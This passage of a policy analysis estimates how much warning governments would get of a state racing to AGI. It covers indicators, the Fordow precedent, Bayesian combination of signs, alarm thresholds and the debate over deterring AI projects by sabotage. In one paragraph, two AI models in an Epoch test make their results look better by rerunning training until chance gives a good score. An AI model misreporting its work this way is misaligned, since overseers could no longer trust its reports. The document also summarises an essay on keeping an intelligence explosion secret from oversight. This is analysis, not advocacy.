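| Existing chips, one project | 7 − (1 + 24) = −18 | 15 − (3 + 12) = 0 | 30 − (6 + 6) = 18 |
| Covert, a tenth of the computing power | 30 − (12 + 48) = −30 | 60 − (12 + 36) = 12 | 132 − (12 + 24) = 96 |

The second case gives 12, 18 or 30 months less warning than the first, equal to the construction time. The physical sign with the longest lead time disappears, and better satellite coverage can't restore it. Observers would have to infer the state's order from indirect signs, such as cloud prices, in less time than development takes.

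The United States could follow the second case more easily than China, because its companies already have many more chips. China might combine the first two cases by starting a project on pooled chips while the state built more data centers. Observers would see the construction, but the project could be well advanced by the time the data centers opened.

In the middle column, the covert project gives more warning than the pooled one, but only because it is so slow. Over five years, a company with ten times its computing power would probably reach AGI first. A covert project would be more dangerous if it stole a nearly finished model, because development might then take only months.

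D could also exceed the high values. If AGI needs a discovery that nobody has made, D could be decades in all three cases.

### The indicators compared

The next table gives lead times, in months before AGI, for the middle version of the first case, a 36-month race. S marks an entry based on a source or a documented case, and J marks a judgment. A lead time that combines a documented interval with the assumed 12 months of development has both letters.

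| Indicator | Lead time | Ease of concealment | Commonest innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches and plans | 36 or more (J) | Very easy (S) | Industrial policy (S) |
| Budget lines | 24 to 36 (J) | Moderate, as with the Manhattan Project's funds (S) | Support for AI in general (S) |
| A new body with power over ministries | About 24, by analogy with China's bomb committee (S, J) | Easy: that committee was secret (S) | Overlapping mandates (J) |
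| Orders to chip factories | 17 or more (S, J) | Hard abroad, easier at home (J) | Growing commercial demand (S) |
| Smuggled chips | 12 to 24 (J) | Moderate: estimates of the share detected run from 10 to 80 percent (S) | Export controls (S) |
| Chips taken from paying users | About 12 (J) | Hard on a large scale (J) | A company's own training run (J) |
| Substations and transformers | 30 or more (J) | Hard for large sites (J) | Factories and cryptocurrency mines (S) |
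| Data-center construction | 27 to 40 (S, J) | Hard for large sites, easier below about 10 MW (S) | Demand from customers (S) |
| Priority for electricity | 12 to 24 (J) | Moderate (J) | A local government favoring one investor (J) |
| Experts gathering at one employer | 24 to 36 (J) | Moderate (J) | A company that pays well (S) |
| Publication silence | Up to 36 (S) | Easy with decoy papers (J) | Commercial secrecy (S) |
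| Travel restrictions | 24 to 36 (J) | Hard, because families talk (J) | Fear of losing staff and technology (S) |
| Models kept from the public | 0 to 12 (J) | Moderate: companies can cite safety (J) | A security review (S) |
| Isolated networks and vetted staff | A few months to 24 (S) | Moderate (J) | Spying or a cyberattack (J) |

The lead times for construction can exceed the length of the race because some real sites took longer to build than the middle case assumes. In the 15-month race of the second case, construction and substations are no longer among the signs, and the speeches, recruitment and travel rules could appear at most 15 months before AGI unless the government had prepared in advance. The table also leaves out r, which could be 17 months, longer than the entire second race, for an analyst who wanted to be sure that half of a group's papers had stopped.

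### How long it took to find Iran's enrichment plants

Nuclear programs provide a rough check on s and r, because several governments have built secret facilities that others later exposed. The best-dated case is Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* uses commercial images to place the start of construction between January 2006 and June 2007. Ghosh's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* reports that the CIA noticed in 2006 that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain. But the agency's director, Leon Panetta, told Ghosh that the CIA became highly confident about the site's purpose only in early 2009. The United States, Britain and France revealed the plant on September 25, 2009.

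Based on these dates, s was less than a year, and r was between two and three years for the CIA itself. The public and the international inspectors had to wait several more months. Kimball (2009) reports in *CIA Knew of 'Secret' Iran Facility* that President Obama withheld the information to use as leverage in talks. So r depends on who has to be convinced, and a government that already knows may have reasons not to tell its allies.

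The start of construction is less certain than the images suggest. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) says that work began between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006. Iran told inspectors that it had started in 2007, but FDD (2019), a Washington think tank, used documents from Iran's nuclear archive to argue that this was false. With the earlier start, s would have been two to four years. But the American research group ISIS (2009) cautions that Iran may have taken over an existing military tunnel, so the entrances visible in 2004 may have had nothing to do with enrichment at that time. Analysts would face the same problem if a state moved chips into an old factory, because the age of a building doesn't reveal when its purpose changed.

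Reporters also disagree about what the CIA understood in 2006. IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) reports that the American agencies' joint estimate of 2007 mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site, although the mountain had been under constant surveillance because of its tunnels. A senior official also conceded that the agencies did not see construction that looked like an enrichment plant until early 2009. Panetta had an interest in dating his agency's knowledge early, and IPS relied on an unnamed source for the text of the estimate. In Panetta's account, an ambiguous sign appeared early and took years to interpret, while in the IPS account a clear sign appeared late and officials understood it quickly. In both accounts s + r comes to about three years from the start of work in 2006, so the disagreement makes little difference to the warning time.

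The western agencies had been looking for a second plant since Iran's first, at Natanz, was exposed in 2002, so they knew what kind of building to expect. (Iran had started on Natanz in about 2000, so that secret lasted roughly two years.) Even so, Fordow was only one of several suspected sites. A British official quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* compared the work to staking out a building where something is obviously wrong but the evidence is incomplete.

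Iraq did better at hiding its nuclear program. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) recounts that inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared sites but largely missed an extensive secret effort that came to light in 1991. The record may also be biased toward short delays, since it can't include facilities that nobody has found.

The warning about Fordow was still useful, because the plant was unfinished when inspectors arrived a month after its exposure. The 36 months assumed for r in the middle version of the covert case is a little longer than the CIA needed for Fordow. The 12 months assumed for an open data center or a pooling order is much shorter, because the activity itself is assumed to be public and only its purpose is in doubt. If observers took 30 months to interpret a pooling order, about as long as they took with Fordow, W in the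 second case would be 15 − (3 + 30) = −18 months.

An AI project would be harder to interpret than an enrichment plant. Allison and Herzog explain that a bomb's final assembly can take place in a small laboratory, so monitors concentrate on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, which needs large buildings or gives off detectable emissions. Analysts had answered most of their question once they identified Fordow as a secret enrichment plant, but analysts who identify a data center still have to find out what it is for. Physicists also know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, whereas nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs. Iran had a legal duty to declare its nuclear facilities to inspectors, and there is no equivalent duty for AI.

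Allison and Herzog make two further points that apply to AI. A state hiding a program may start to sprint if it fears exposure, so other states' suspicion can shorten D. They also find that governments have tended to improve their detection methods in bursts, after a failure such as Iraq, while the technologies that help a secret program improve steadily. If governments treat AI the same way, r may stay long until after the first race they miss.

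### What is shortening D

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR reported in November that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Over a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months means growth by a factor of

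2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

If a government took 12 months to decide what a sign meant, the racing state's models could progress from 27-hour tasks to 270-hour tasks (nearly seven working weeks) in that time.

The trend looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that is only about four months of progress.

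It is much less clear how closely time horizons track progress toward AGI. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Even if horizons in real work also grew tenfold a year, OpenAI's would be about 18 months behind. Naam finds that horizons in real work are growing more slowly than that, so the gap is widening.

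Growth in computing power also shortens D. Epoch AI estimated that the largest data center in mid-2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents and expected the largest in 2026 to have 1.4 million. A training run that took 100 days at the 2024 data center would take about a week at the 2026 one. This growth also makes the second case more likely, because a state with more chips already running has less to build after it decides to race.

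The third influence is the use of AI in AI research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. METR placed staff inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much such work speeds up progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast on a combined benchmark score as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the estimated speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

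If a pooled project doubled its pace in this way, the 12 months of development in the second case would become six, and W would fall from zero to −6 months. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agrees that the results point to an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a shortage could still slow them later, though it has not prevented a doubling so far.

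Other measurements are less dramatic. IFP notes that as of August 2026 Epoch AI's own benchmarking showed no recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* did find acceleration on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models on problems with checkable answers. In July, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that no model in that family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

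The most direct evidence that D may not collapse soon is a test of whether AI can invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to devise a new training technique. Epoch compared their results with a technique that people had recently published and the models had never seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's improvement, but its method slowed training, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Newer models that apparently remembered the published technique did better but still failed to match it.

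This was one technique, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have. Still, it suggests that AI can speed up a lot of research work but can't yet replace the people who have the ideas. Both models also made their results look better than they were, partly by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. A spy who stole their write-ups would have overestimated the project's progress.

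The disagreement about pace affects warning most in the second case. Development takes up nearly all of D in that case, so doubling the speed of research can remove most of the time anyone would have to interpret the signs. In a race that has to wait for new buildings, faster research saves no time until the chips are running, unless the state already has other chips to use.

### Rapid progress behind closed doors

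D also depends on progress that outsiders can't see. Stix and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems always exist first inside the companies that develop them. A company whose models can do AI research has an incentive to use them for that work and release fewer of them, so some systems might never leave the company.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company could even keep an intelligence explosion secret. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems that improve AI would quickly take it beyond human ability in every important field. The company might want to avoid theft, nationalization, a government order to slow down or a reaction from competitors. AI workers would make the secret easier to keep than human staff would. A small group of scientists could direct thousands of them, and the company could keep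 them on its premises, record their conversations and erase their memories. It could also move other employees to harmless projects and use AI to watch for anyone planning to leak the secret.

The essay takes several objections seriously:

- Hundreds of employees might notice the acceleration, and some would talk. The essay replies that far fewer people would need to know once AI did most of the work.
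- Foreign intelligence services might find out anyway. The essay counts this as a reason for governments to put less pressure on companies to keep the work secret, and has no detailed answer to it.
- Data centers and their electricity use are hard to hide. But most of them would be standing before the explosion began, and their appearance wouldn't change.
- Companies need to raise billions of dollars, which is easier with an impressive product. They could keep selling weaker models, or sell limited access to a few rich industries such as finance.
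- Developers might need customers to use their best models in order to improve them. The essay leaves this one unanswered too.

The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. One commenter doubted that progress would jump so suddenly, and thought competition would leave each developer with less to gain from being slightly ahead. The reply on chips seems the strongest, because it matches what satellites can and can't show. The reply on employees depends on how completely AI can replace them, and Epoch AI's test suggests that a project today would still need quite a few human researchers.

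Anthropic's recent history offers some evidence on both sides. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so someone testing only public models could reasonably have missed it. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

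But Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to publish its main conclusions. The company also told investors, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it might be about to reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. So the secret was only partial, and it lasted months rather than years. A Chinese company with no foreign evaluators or American shareholders would have less reason to disclose so much, and an American company under a classified contract might not be allowed to.

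The same case gives a recent value for part of r. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months later, after about 15 interviews and extensive access to internal data. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles in roughly that time. A foreign intelligence service without such access would probably take longer.

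A company's secret progress could lead a state to race. Officials might decide to do so only after learning that the company's models were rapidly improving themselves, when the data centers were already running and much of the research was done. D would be measured from that late decision and might be only a few months. Foreign observers would see almost none of the early signs in the table, because the state would have had no reason to produce them.

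An employee could still raise the alarm, but the essay warns that outsiders might dismiss a dramatic claim as hype. Commenters on the essay suggested that a whistleblower bring records of the models' research or a lot of internal correspondence. One added that a company could weaken a true warning by arranging frequent false leaks beforehand. An outside analyst might notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using. To show this, the analyst would need to know how many requests the company served and how much computation each took, and the company could keep both figures secret.

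## Combining the signs and deciding when to raise the alarm

No single sign seen so far would be enough to show that a state had decided to race, so an analyst has to combine several weak ones. Probability theory gives a rule for doing this. A government then has to decide whether the combined evidence justifies acting. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm a false alarm would do and how much harm missing a real race would do.

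### Multiplying the odds

The rule works with odds. If an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a state is racing, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each new observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio (how much more probable it is in a race than otherwise):

posterior odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observations, and the posterior odds are the odds after them. Suppose that chip smuggling into a country rises sharply (a ratio of 3), its government gives chip factories emergency funding (2), and its cloud companies cut their customers' capacity (4). Then the posterior odds are

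(1 ÷ 19) × 3 × 2 × 4 ≈ 1.26,

and the probability of a race is 1.26 ÷ (1 + 1.26), or about 56 percent. Three signs that prove little separately have turned an unlikely race into a slightly better than even bet.

Errors in the ratios multiply too. If the analyst had overestimated each ratio by half, the true product would be about 7 instead of 24, and the probability would be 27 percent.

The ratios also depend on what other reasons states might have for showing the same signs, such as industrial policy or an ordinary boom. Suppose that 95 percent of racing states would build large data centers, and that 90 percent of other states would do so during a commercial AI boom but only 20 percent in a slump. An analyst who knows that a boom is under way should use a ratio of 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. In a slump, the ratio would be 95 ÷ 20, or almost 5.

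### Signs with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent once we know whether the state is racing. New export controls could break this condition in the example, because they would encourage smuggling, give the government a reason to fund chip factories and leave cloud companies short of chips, whether or not the state was racing.

Suppose, for illustration, that smuggling rises in 60 percent of races and 20 percent of other cases, emergency funding appears in 80 percent and 40 percent respectively, and capacity cuts appear in 80 percent and 20 percent. If the signs are independent, all three occur together in 38.4 percent of races and 1.6 percent of other cases, which gives the ratio of 24. But suppose export controls often produce all three at once, so that the signs occur together in 50 percent of races and 10 percent of other cases. The joint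 ratio is then only 5, which makes the posterior odds 5 ÷ 19 and the probability of a race about 21 percent.

An analyst who knows about the chip controls can look for signs of a race that the controls alone wouldn't produce. For example, controls would lead many companies to buy smuggled chips, but wouldn't make them hand those chips to one developer.

Reports can also share a source. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the military began planning a response. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model,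 and the military had quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Every office that received the report had the same piece of evidence, so an analyst who counts warnings of an AGI race has to trace each one back to its origin before treating them as independent evidence.

### When a sign is missing

A missing sign also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose that 90 percent of racing states would show a sign, and 10 percent of other states would. The sign would then be absent in 10 percent of racing states and 90 percent of the others, so its absence has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. An analyst who had put the probability of a race at 5 percent would lower it to about 0.6 percent.

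Concealment removes most of this reassurance. If racing states hid the sign so well that only 30 percent showed it, its absence would have a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78, and the analyst's estimate would fall only from 5 percent to about 4. Seeing the sign would also be weaker evidence, because its ratio would fall from 9 to 3.

How much an analyst can infer from not seeing a sign depends on how hard someone has looked for it and how easily the state could hide it. An analyst who has bought no recent satellite images of Inner Mongolia, for example, can't conclude that no new data center has been built there.

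### Where the starting probability comes from

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the best-documented estimate for the United States, which comes from a three-hour workshop in 2025. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered a milestone called AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving algorithms. They assumed that someone in the United States would be the first to build such a system, by the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when development started and stopped.

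The average answer was 34 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent. The experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. Participants thought the most likely form was a consortium of several laboratories, at 14 percent, followed by a contract with one company, at 9 percent. They gave 4 percent to nationalizing a company partway through the work and 3 percent to legally compelling a company to do it.

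The organizers also showed them how often the government had led comparable American projects:

| Past projects | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% |
| Technologies with civilian and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Important AI models | 23% |

Someone who sees AGI as the next Apollo program will therefore start with a far higher estimate than someone who sees it as the next language model. Discussion hardly changed participants' minds. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimate for a similar question was just 13 percent.

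A project that met the workshop's definition might not be a race, since a government could take over AI development to slow it down. A government could also race and lose to a private company, or direct private firms without acquiring their model. Neither case would count toward the 34 percent. Four participants argued that the government would move too slowly if the milestone came within several years, and that argument has become stronger as AI research has accelerated.

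The estimate also covers a decade, while an analyst wants to know whether a government has decided by now. If the chance is the same in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035, it is

1 − 0.66^(1/10) ≈ 4 percent a year.

The ends of the interval give priors of about 1 and 9 percent. A combined likelihood ratio of 24 raises these to 22 and 70 percent, so the prior can matter as much as the signs.

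No comparable forecast exists for China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that the country does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But an analyst can't safely use such a judgment as a prior. Experts base these views partly on Chinese speeches, chips and data centers, so updating them with the likelihood ratios for those same signs would count the evidence twice. A prior based on historical comparisons avoids this problem, though the comparisons may not fit AI well.

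### China and the United States in late 2026

The next table applies the method to both countries. The ratios are rough judgments based on the evidence for each sign. A ratio of 1 means the observation doesn't help tell whether the state is racing, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against a race.

| Sign | China | Ratio | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and plans | Firm targets for adoption, none for AGI | 1 | Much talk of a race, no AGI target in law | 1 |
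| Budgets | No known cut elsewhere to pay for AGI | 0.9 | No known cut, and more open accounts | 0.7 |
| New authority | None known | 0.9 | A task force with no known power over chips or money | 1 |
| Chip purchases | Limits on imports from Nvidia | 0.5 | Nvidia allowed to sell H200s to China | 0.7 |
| Chips taken from paying users | None known | 0.7 | None known | 0.4 |
| Data centers | Fast growth, with customers to explain it | 1 | Faster growth, with customers to explain it | 1 |
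| Electricity | No site known to have jumped the queue | 0.9 | Developers still waiting for connections | 0.8 |
| Researchers | Spread among competing firms | 0.9 | Spread among competing firms | 0.8 |
| Publications | DeepSeek and others still releasing weights | 0.8 | Less disclosure, for commercial reasons | 1 |
| Restrictions on people | Approval for foreign travel, even for some families | 2 | No general restrictions | 0.9 |
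| Models kept from the public | A few, for commercial reasons | 1 | An 18-day order and one limited release | 1.5 |

The absence of a sign is stronger evidence against a race in the United States than in China, because a US race would be harder to hide. For example, the pooling of companies' chips might come to light in six cases out of ten in the United States, but only three in ten in China.

Several rows in each column record something that nobody has seen, and a state able to hide one of these things could probably hide the others. It is safer to count them once, using the strongest ratio among them, which is 0.7 for China and 0.4 for the United States. The other ratios that differ from 1 then give

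China: 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.56

United States: 0.4 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.42

If the starting probability of a race decision is 5 percent, the signs lower it to about 3 percent for China and 2 percent for the United States. If it is 20 percent, they lower it to about 12 and 10 percent. The signs are evidence against a race in both countries, but the difference between the two is too small to mean anything. Even if China's travel restrictions were given a ratio of 4 instead of 2, its probability would be just under 6 percent, close to the 5 percent starting point.

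The rows that best distinguish a race concern sacrifices. Beijing turned away chips that a racing government would want, and Washington let a rival buy some, both of which are evidence against a race. China's travel restrictions are the strongest evidence for one, because they burden important people, but a fear of losing staff explains them nearly as well. Speeches and data centers attract far more attention than these signs but hardly affect the result.

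AGI could be near even if the probability that the United States has decided to race is low, because American companies could reach it without a government decision. A government that feared American AGI would have to watch those companies as closely as it watched officials.

### How the United States looks from Beijing

A Chinese analyst could agree with every fact in the American column and still reach a much higher number. Rendall and colleagues note that the president has declared that whoever wins AI wins. A commission that advises Congress has asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Federal agencies must now call AI "super intelligence", the director of national intelligence leads a task force with that name, and the government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models for 18 days.

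Suppose the analyst assigns likelihood ratios of 1.5 to the talk of a race, 2 to the task force and 3 to the ban on foreigners. These multiply to 9, which raises a 5 percent prior to 32 percent. The analyst might also assume that classified contracts could hide any pooling of chips, and so not count its absence as evidence against a race. An American would object that the president talks this way about many things, that the task force has no known powers and that the ban came from a dispute over security flaws. A foreign analyst may not know Washington well enough to raise these objections, just as American analysts may not know how to interpret Chinese slogans.

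Some recent events point away from a race. Worries about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Its *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. A government in a race would have little reason to let its best laboratories propose a slowdown. But executives' statements are weak evidence until a company delays a model because of them, and a suspicious reader in Beijing could see the proposal as a trick to slow China down.

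Beijing also has reason to worry about how quickly the United States could race by pooling its companies' chips. That speed makes it more harmful to miss a decision to race, though it doesn't make such a decision more likely.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A false alarm and a miss both do harm, and how much depends on what a government would do after an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the other state is racing. Let *C* be the harm an action does if the state isn't racing, and *B* the net benefit if it is. The action is worthwhile when the expected benefit, *p* × *B*, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − *p*) × *C*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

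*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The next table applies this to five actions, with invented costs and benefits in arbitrary units.

| Action | Harm if there is no race | Net benefit if there is | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy more images and assign more analysts | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Ask the other government for an explanation | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Tighten export controls | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Disable a data center with a cyberattack | 400 | 100 | 80% |
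| Destroy data centers with missiles | 9,900 | 100 | 99% |

With these numbers, a 21 percent chance of a race would justify collecting more intelligence and asking the state a direct question, but not punishing it. At 56 percent, a government could also tighten export controls. Both figures are far below the threshold for sabotage. The present estimates for China and the United States would justify, at most, buying more images.

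The threshold for collection is so low because a mistake does little harm and the government can correct it. A cyberattack on an innocent state could provoke retaliation and would lead that state to hide its data centers. An attack may do more harm than good even when the suspicion is correct, because a racing state might rebuild quickly or go to war. If so, no probability that the state is racing would be high enough to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that leaders might take the risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, as American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

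A short warning time creates pressure to act on weaker evidence. A government with 18 months of warning can spend three of them checking a report. A government that expects no warning can't do this, but it can prepare the easier responses beforehand, for example by agreeing on a channel for urgent questions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends an emergency channel modeled on the American CRITIC system, which in its first year cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster internal messages would help only a little, however, because they wouldn't shorten months of argument about what the evidence means.

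No formula can determine how to weigh a false alarm against a missed warning either, since that depends on what a government fears most. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

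A threshold for raising the alarm works best if leaders set it before the evidence arrives. If they set it during a scare, they are likely to choose whatever number justifies what they already want to do.

### Deterrence by sabotage

An influential proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would make sabotage a standing policy. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that this threat would deter every state from trying. The possible attacks escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers and wider hostilities.

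The proposal includes both a prediction and a recommendation. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates them in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and estimates how likely the prediction is to come true if the United States leads. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China will then respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. The prediction requires all three, so its overall probability is about 25 percent.

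Delaney's calculation leaves open how China would know when to attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) makes this its main objection. It argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that the work takes place in too many laboratories to watch. Spying on a rival's project can also look like an attempt to steal it. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race and attack. It might also miss a new algorithm and fail to act in time.

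Arnold is right about how little chips and buildings can reveal, because most of the physical signs have ratios close to 1. His other points are weaker. DeepSeek's R1 model, his example of an unexpected breakthrough, surprised American officials with what a Chinese company could do, but it wasn't evidence that Beijing had decided to race. And if research remains scattered among competing laboratories, that is a reason to doubt that the state is racing. A careful analyst wouldn't make much of a stockpile of chips either. But the false report about the Chinese ship led to plans for an interception, so a deterrence policy can't depend on analysts being careful.

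An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute strengthens Arnold's case with an example from 1949. After the first Soviet nuclear test, American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles in paper filters, about as clear a sign as intelligence services ever get. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence. According to the essay, there will probably be no equivalent of these filters for detecting superintelligence.

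David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, focuses on where to draw the line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that the other side can't get what it wants without crossing a red line and that the line can be monitored. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as the line. Abecassis objects that this leaves almost no time to respond, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. The plan is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

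Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. Abecassis notes that the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them. He would set the threshold earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers.

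The circularity is a serious problem but not a fatal one, because ordinary spying gives some information without anyone's consent. Abecassis's earlier line would be much easier to watch, but dozens of commercial data centers might already be over it, so crossing it would reveal nothing about a decision to race. The line would in effect limit advanced AI for everyone, as Abecassis intends, and governments would have to accept that limit first. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over red lines for much the same reason. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself.

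### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their policy. This is only partly convincing, because although states would misread each other anyway, the result of a mistake depends on what they have prepared to do. After a false alarm, a government with no plan for sabotage might waste money on chips, while one that had promised to attack would be under pressure to do it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will prepare such attacks whatever anyone recommends, since military hackers already do so as part of their job. If they are right, rules about when to use these attacks would be better than none.

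They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a vague line is much less useful when the other side can cross it unseen. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas automated research could begin inside a data center without any outward change.

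Hendrycks and Khoja write that in most projections, automated research takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to respond. Years would probably be enough, but months might not be, since METR's review of Anthropic took nearly four months and the CIA's judgment on Fordow took more than two years.

Their best argument is that the ladder lets a state begin with small interventions and watch the response, so it doesn't need to be certain at the start. They argue that if the rival refuses to talk and hardens its data centers, its hostile intentions become clear. Starting small is sensible, and it fits the lower thresholds for smaller actions. The test of intentions is less reliable, because an innocent state would also harden its data centers after an attack, so this response would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Requesting an explanation or an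 inspection would be a better first step, since an innocent state would have more reason to agree than a racing one, although it too might refuse in order to protect its secrets.

Some critics doubt that anyone would gain enough from superintelligence to justify such a policy. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. If the second country could catch up before the leader gained a permanent advantage, failing to detect a race would do less harm, and the threshold for sabotage would rise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. AI development has sped up in the past year, which makes this more plausible but also leaves less time to gather evidence before an attack.

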